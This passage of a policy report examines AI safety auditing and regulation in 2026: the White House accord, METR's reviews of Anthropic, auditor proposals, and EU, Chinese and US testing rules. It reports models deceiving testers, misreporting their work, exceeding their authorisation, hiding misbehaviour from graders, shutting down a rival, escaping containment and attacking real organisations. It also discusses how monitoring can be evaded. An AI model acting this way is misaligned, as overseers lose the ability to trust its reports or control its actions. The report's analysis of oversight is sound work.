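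In the cryptography case, the companies have a good reason to withhold their methods. It is less clear whether they should name the affected algorithms. System owners need the names to decide what to replace first, but attackers with capable AI models could use them to decide where to search. The names may not stay secret anyway, because one outside expert has already tried to infer them from the methods that the NSA's guidance singled out. The companies have less reason to withhold the dates when they found the weaknesses and told the government. Even approximate dates would let outsiders judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", and would probably reveal little about the mathematics.

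## Company self-policing and outside auditors

Much of what the public knows about the intrusions of 2026 comes from companies that searched their own records and published what they found. The Trump administration made such self-examination central to its approach to AI safety on September 29, 2026, when six companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves and have outsiders check the results.

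### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one page of signatures. President Trump signed it with chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

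Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
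2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and public companies already use much the same structure, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The idea is that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work.

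The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies even to models a company never intends to sell, such as the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

In the third layer, the auditor judges only whether the controls work, not whether the model is safe. In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly flagged suspicious activity by its agents, but staff let the test continue. An auditor who checked only the tool would have rated it well.

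### What the accord leaves open

Financial auditors work from published rules, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions about a company's books. The accord contains no comparable standard for AI. The companies will "meet regularly" to write one, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

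The accord also gives auditors no right to see any particular model, record or member of staff. It does not require anyone to publish an audit, and it sets no qualifications for auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) how an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, test what it has agreed to test and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a verdict on the whole system. The same firm might also have helped to design the controls it is judging. The risk she describes is real, although Schellman sells audits of this type and would benefit from stricter rules.

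The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a signatory for breaking its word. That would be easier if the promises were more precise, since a company can keep its promise to hire an auditor by hiring a weak one for a narrow job.

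The accord also had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. This is a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC is one of its vice chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
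|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |

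The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The audit itself has no deadline, so a board committee could review the company's compliance on January 31 without an audit report. The standards are also "internal", according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), which suggests that each company will write its own. The dates do give outsiders something to check, since by New Year's Day a journalist will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

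### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The best example so far of a company policing itself is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed the day before the signing (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

In OpenAI's own alignment tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

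Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would carry on when it should have stopped. A capability evaluation would probably have counted the persistence as progress, and the NSA's classified hacking benchmark might not have caught the problem either.

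A day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced its decision to hold the model back, which left it without a new flagship model until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. No law required the decision, and no official is known to have asked for it.

Outsiders could verify only that the model did not go on sale. Jain said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the evaluations. Without their names, scores and pass marks, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether an earlier model with similar results went on sale. Jain's high bar was for models released to users, so the decision does not show whether OpenAI's staff kept using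 this one.

It is also hard to draw conclusions from a single good decision, because a company that saw similar results and launched anyway would have no reason to announce it. The public therefore hears about self-policing mostly when it works or when it fails badly enough to hurt someone outside the company.

Other evidence about OpenAI from the same weeks is mixed. On September 20, an agent in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models while it added precautions. In October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned. In an essay quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, he wrote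 that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He also wrote that the debate needed to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the companies' culture.

### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has gone further than other developers in letting an outsider examine its reasoning. It periodically publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them.

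For the first review, in 2025, Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In the next review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the risks of automated AI research, and said it expected changes to the public report. These reviews are voluntary. The current safety policy commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full external review, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

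On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, in which it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the reasons. In one controlled experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. In other tests, it hid its bad behaviour from the people grading it.

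On October 20, METR published its review of the report's section on misalignment. Its reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they believed this mainly for one reason.

A developer can argue that a model will not cause a disaster because it lacks the ability, because it has no tendency to try, or because monitoring and other safeguards would stop it. METR relied mostly on the first argument. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

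After seeing the withheld examples, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and only someone with access to the private material could have known that.

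The review also shows how quickly an audit can become outdated. It described the risk as of July but appeared in late October. In the meantime, Anthropic had kept training new models, and METR was already working inside the company to find out how fast they were improving.

### What METR could not publish about Anthropic's speed

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its findings on November 5.

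METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this number. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

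In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from the company's latest model at up to 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and because a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

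These results make the October review less reassuring. METR had agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and those abilities were now growing twice as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At the new rate, models would improve about as much in the 11 weeks METR spent on its assessment as they used to in five months.

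METR also compared its findings with the risk report Anthropic had published in August, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outside auditors exist to make this sort of correction, which no reader of the public report could have made.

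But readers could not check METR's work either. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, according to the translated summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept its overall conclusions, added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

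Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

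This is a reasonable argument for keeping some details from rivals, but a weaker one for letting the company under review decide alone what to remove, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

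### Two plans for a profession of AI auditors

METR's reviews were one-off arrangements, each on terms agreed with the company. Two proposals would make auditing more regular.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose that outside experts verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against agreed standards. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company as well as individual models. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some of the relevant details secret and because interpreting those details takes expertise.

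Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, so readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels depend partly on methods that nobody has yet developed.

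An assurance level measures how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, whereas the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues describe what a tester can do with a model. A tester could have deep access to a model for a month and still have to rely on the company's account of how its staff use the model. METR's November assessment probably belongs in the lower half of the assurance scale despite its unusual access, because it was time-limited and used data that Anthropic supplied.

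Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks, proposes the second plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers who meet them. Developers who chose to take part would have regular audits and, in return, could not be sued when someone else misused their model to cause harm. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

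Ball's plan gives developers a reason to accept an audit without forcing them to. The more they fear lawsuits, the stronger that reason is. In the earlier invented example, a model's possible flaw has an expected harm of $100 million, and a $30 million test would prevent 80% of it. Suppose that all the harm would come from misuse, and that certification consists of that test and costs the same.

A developer that bears 10% of the harm expects to lose $10 million without the test, so it would not pay $30 million for a certificate. One that bears 35% expects to lose $35 million. The test alone would save it only $28 million, which is less than the $30 million price, but a certificate would remove the whole $35 million, so it would now agree to be tested. A developer that bears 50% would run the test anyway, because the test alone saves it $40 million. In this example, the offer changes the decision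 only for developers whose share is between 30% and 37.5%. Developers with a larger share would get legal protection for testing they would have done anyway, and the victims of any flaw the test missed would lose their claim.

Real developers face other pressures, and a certificate might also win customers or lower insurance costs. Ball also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set technical standards, because courts rule on one case at a time, long after the event. But protection from liability is valuable only where liability is already a serious threat, and a certified developer has less financial reason to do more than its certificate requires.

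### Who pays the auditor?

Under the accord, each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees this freedom as a strength because it avoids government licensing, but it also lets a company look for a lenient auditor.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its work. It does accept free model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses, which it says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could withdraw this support. Donations are also unlikely to pay for six thorough audits every few months.

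Ball's plan leaves the conflict of interest in place. Developers would be the certifiers' customers, and with only a handful of large developers to compete for, certifiers might try to win business by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence would discourage this, but only if the government noticed. Assurance levels would help readers spot a shallow audit, but not a lenient one. Paying certifiers from a common fund, and having someone other than the companies choose who audits whom, would address the problem more directly. Neither the accord nor the December deadlines provide for such a fund.

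### Who grants access?

At present, the company decides what outside auditors can see and how much of it they can publish. Anthropic let METR see far more than earlier evaluators had seen, then removed most of the best evidence from the public version. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the incidents in which its models attacked real organisations. The total is now four, after Anthropic found another from January 2026. Agreeing to the investigation is good practice, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's invitation, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

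Ball's certifiers would have more leverage, because they could refuse a certificate to a developer that withheld records. Developers could still stay out of the scheme, though, and those with the weakest safeguards might have the most reason to. Under the plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a company that allowed auditors only a brief look could not claim a high assurance level. But it could accept a low rating and carry on unless large customers, insurers, governments or the law required a higher one. Illinois has already made safety audits compulsory for some developers.

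### Who checks the auditor?

The accord leaves this to a committee of the company's own board. Directors can ask an auditor hard questions, but they answer to shareholders and may be unable to tell whether a technical test was any good.

METR's case is harder because there is no sign that it did poor work. It disclosed its uncertainties and criticised a company whose cooperation it depends on. But an outside expert who thinks METR's estimate is too high or too low cannot examine the evidence to explain why. A second reviewer with the same access could do so without making the evidence public. Desai would add accreditation and independent reviews of auditors' work, both normal in her profession. California has passed laws to set up a process for validating AI auditors.

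Ball gives government the job of overseeing certifiers, so it needs staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. CAISI has the most relevant experience of any US agency, but it has little money and no settled leadership. A government that can revoke a certifier's licence could also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Many people already fear that the White House chooses its trusted partners this way. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this risk.

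Financial auditors had no strong overseer until after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, and the next year Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Fees from public companies pay for most of the board's work, but the companies do not choose its inspectors, who can demand an auditor's working papers. An equivalent body for AI would need to see the material that developers now redact.

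## Compulsory testing in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both legally require companies to test their AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to look for dangers and lets a regulator check their work. In China, companies must assess a generative AI service and submit it to officials before the public can use it. The European rules focus on very large-scale harm, while China's tests mostly concern what a chatbot will write about politics and other sensitive subjects.

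### Which models the EU law covers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for developers of general-purpose models apply to models "with systemic risk", those that could cause serious harm across the EU. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current definition. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

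A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per model weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the threshold.

Computation is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers might pick up dangerous skills with little computation. The Commission can itself designate such a model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if someone has noticed the model.

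A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. The duties also apply to models that anyone can download, which the US framework reportedly leaves out. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

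### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on the models' safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the models' development, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

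The article specifies no test or pass mark. In July 2025, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) set out one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

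Signatories must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. They write a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, send the AI Office a report on its risks and tests. As under the Seoul commitments, each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, but an official can now ask it to justify those choices.

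### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The Code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access they should get, which can include the model's internal activity, the probabilities it assigns to words, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Some of this access matches the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but the developer and the evaluator still have to agree on the details.

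One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but a new flagship should not qualify. The second condition is weak because it depends on what the developer knows. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor because it tested for deception, and a company that had not done so would have known of no difference.

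The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so some searches will fail. But the developer also sets the fee, timetable and confidentiality terms, and unattractive terms would make failure more likely. The AI Office can question the result afterwards, but it does not choose the evaluator.

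### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the Code, a company's deadline for its first report depends on the harm. The company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Anthropic's discovery that its models had attacked real organisations shows how this might work. The company had found three incidents by July 24, 2026. If officials counted them as serious breaches, the deadline would have been July 29, the day before Anthropic told the public. The time limit runs only from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the months before Anthropic's search would not have counted.

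### The AI Office's powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has four main powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf:

- **Requesting information.** It can demand a developer's test records and anything else it needs to judge compliance.
- **Evaluating a model.** It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
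- **Ordering measures.** It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Fining.** It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Refusing access or giving misleading answers is enough to incur a fine.

The third power includes a clause that lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but the clause does not mention Article 55. If a developer tested its model badly, the Commission could fine the developer, restrict the model, or evaluate the model and then order the developer to reduce any serious risk, but it is unclear whether the Commission could use that clause to order better testing.

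The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they run. No outside tester described so far has a legal right to this kind of access. Experts who work for the Commission must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the past 12 months.

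Under the same regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer gets the preliminary findings, at least 21 days to respond and access to the evidence. It can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5.

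The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change these powers or the definition of systemic risk. It postponed parts of the Act that cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some medical and hiring systems. It also expanded the Office's authority over products that a company builds on its own model. When the Office investigates such a product, it can inspect the company's premises and order the company to keep records.

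### The first requests

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the European Commission's first choice. The Commission plans to use its formal powers when these dialogues are not sufficient.

The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press accounts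 have confused the two sets and describe 30 companies answering questions about safety.

Sources also disagree about the date of the requests. Mondaq gives August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the Office, so his date is probably right, and August 29 may be when Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

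When a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission was still reviewing companies' answers. It is not publicly known to have evaluated, fined or recalled any model under these powers.

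### One imagined model, step by step

Suppose an American company is training a model called Kestrel. In March, an early version breaks out of its test environment in one of 400 runs. The company makes some changes, tests the final version 100 times, sees no breakouts and reports none. But the true rate is still one in 400, and a test of 100 runs would miss a problem that rare about 78% of the time.

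| Step | What happens | What the AI Office learns that the company did not choose to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| January: notification | The company sees that Kestrel will pass 10²⁵ operations and notifies the Commission | That the model exists, perhaps sooner than the company would have liked |
| April: testing | The company tests Kestrel and hires an outside evaluator | Nothing yet |
| June: report and release | The company sends its risk report and puts Kestrel on sale without waiting for approval | Little, because the company decides how to describe its tests |
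| August: information request | Officials ask for all breakout tests, including those of earlier versions | The March result, if they ask the right question and the company answers honestly |
| September: tip-off | An employee uses the Office's whistleblower tool | The March result, even if nobody asked about it |
| October: evaluation | Officials run Kestrel 2,000 times with logging switched off | The breakouts themselves, which they would have a 99% chance of seeing at least once |
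| November: measures | The company offers to fix the fault, and the Commission makes the promise binding | Whether the fix works, if officials test it again |

Until August, the Office depends on the company's account. The Office's own test in October provides the first evidence that doesn't rely on the company's honesty or an employee's willingness to come forward. By then, the public has been using Kestrel for four months. Officials could act sooner if the notification or the June report worried them, but they would need a reason to pick Kestrel.

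### Models that never go on sale

The largest gap in the European system is at the research stage. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅网, argues that this leaves out models like OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

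This reading can be disputed. Developers must notify the Commission before a large model is finished, and Article 55 covers risks from "development". Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Some internal use may be covered too. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

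These arguments are strongest for a model that later goes on sale in Europe, because its developer will have to account for how it was built. They are weaker for a research model that stays on American servers. Regulators could still ask OpenAI how it contains its experiments, because it also sells models in the EU, but it is uncertain whether they could demand access to the research model.

### China's assessment and filing system

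China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots:

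1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, or hires someone to do it.
2. It sends the CAC's provincial office an assessment report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. It also gives officials access to the service.
3. Provincial officials test the service with questions of their own, then pass the application to the national CAC for another review.
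4. If the national office is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it.

This is legally a filing, but it works like a licence. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. Companies that build a service on a model already on the list complete a simpler registration with their provincial office.

A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets the company's own tests. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 1, 2025 and keeps much the same approach. It is formally only a recommended standard, but officials use it to judge applications. The 2024 document gave these minimums:

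| What the company checks | Size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 random samples | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

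The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. It must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, which the model has to answer acceptably.

A model can fail completely on one subject and still have a high average score. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of 17 listed risks. If a company included only that minimum, each risk would make up 2.5% of the bank, and a model could give unacceptable answers to every question on three of them and still score about 92.5%. The company also writes the questions. The officials' own tests are a check on both weaknesses, but the CAC does not publish their questions or results.

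### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese documents list 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the country's image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

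Some of this overlaps with safety testing elsewhere, since a model that refuses to promote terrorism may also refuse to help a terrorist. But the tests judge the content of a model's answers, not whether it could break into a company's network, how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, or what it does when it works alone for hours. The 2024 document urged companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but set no questions or pass rates for these risks.

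China has since given these risks more attention. In September 2025 the standards committee behind TC260-003 helped publish version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and adds no test to the filing process. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, call in general terms for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

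Newer, more specific rules have mostly been about content and consumers. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated material. In December 2025 the CAC proposed security assessments for widely used services that imitate human companions.

The filing duty also covers only services offered to the public in China. It does not clearly apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights, or to a model used for research. China's best-known open models may therefore reach foreign users without any official having checked what they can do in cybersecurity or biology.

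### Who decides

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark | The developer, in its own framework; the Commission can challenge it | A national standard for the company's tests; unpublished criteria for the officials' tests |
| Who runs the tests | The developer and an evaluator it chooses; the AI Office if it decides to | The company or a firm it hires, then provincial officials |
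| Who can stop a release | The developer; the Commission by emergency order, or by withdrawal afterwards | The CAC, by not accepting the filing |
| Main subject | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Political and other prohibited content |

China's system gives officials more control over a launch and uses published numbers, which a company can aim for. The EU's system targets the severe harms that frontier testing is usually about, but lets the developer set the most important number, the pass mark. A fixed European pass mark would be easier to enforce but hard to choose well, as OpenAI found when it set a threshold for one of its own biology tests. China can set precise marks partly because officials have already decided which answers they want.

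### Does compulsion close the information gap?

Compulsory testing gives officials some of the information that developers could otherwise withhold. A developer in the EU can no longer refuse to show officials its results, and Chinese officials see every covered service before launch. But officials learn most about what they ask for. A Chinese regulator may know exactly how a model answers questions about Taiwan and nothing about its hacking ability, while a European regulator can demand any test record but must first suspect that it exists.

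Compulsory testing also gives regulators information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but everyone else still lacks it. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the Commission has not published companies' replies to its first safety requests. China publishes the names of approved services but not their test results. A European customer may be safer because the AI Office has seen Kestrel's records, but the customer cannot tell whether the office has seen them.

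Legal duties can make companies less candid, too. Anthropic gave a list of its safeguards' known weaknesses to British and American testers who had no power to punish it. A company's lawyers might object to volunteering such a list to a regulator that can fine it. The Commission's preference for informal dialogue may reduce this problem, but companies know that the same office can later open a case.

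Cost is a common objection. During the drafting of the Code, industry lobbyists complained that it gave outside evaluators far more access than was normal, and that frequent reports would take safety engineers away from more useful work. These burdens matter most to smaller developers. For a large developer, the risk of a fine can make testing worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a $30 million test saved the developer only $8 million, so the developer gained $22 million by skipping it. If the company had a turnover of $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million, and a chance of more than about 4% of paying it would make the test worthwhile. If the likely fine were only $60 million, the chance would have to be more than about 37%.

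Delay is a bigger problem in China than in the EU, because a company in China must wait for officials before launching. The EU has no waiting period, but a developer unsure of the rules can launch elsewhere first. Europeans would then get the model late and could still be exposed to its risks, since an attacker in another country can use it against a European hospital.

**Regulators' skills** may be the hardest limit to remove. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office can draw on its scientific panel of 60 experts and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific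 adviser. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need to build them well, because two months earlier even UK AISI, which has more experience, had lost control of agents in one of its own tests.

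## State laws and proposed federal laws in the United States

Congress has not passed testing rules like the EU's, but three states have more limited laws. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks, including how they test their models. None of these laws sets a pass mark or lets officials hold back a model because of its test results.

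### Who has to comply

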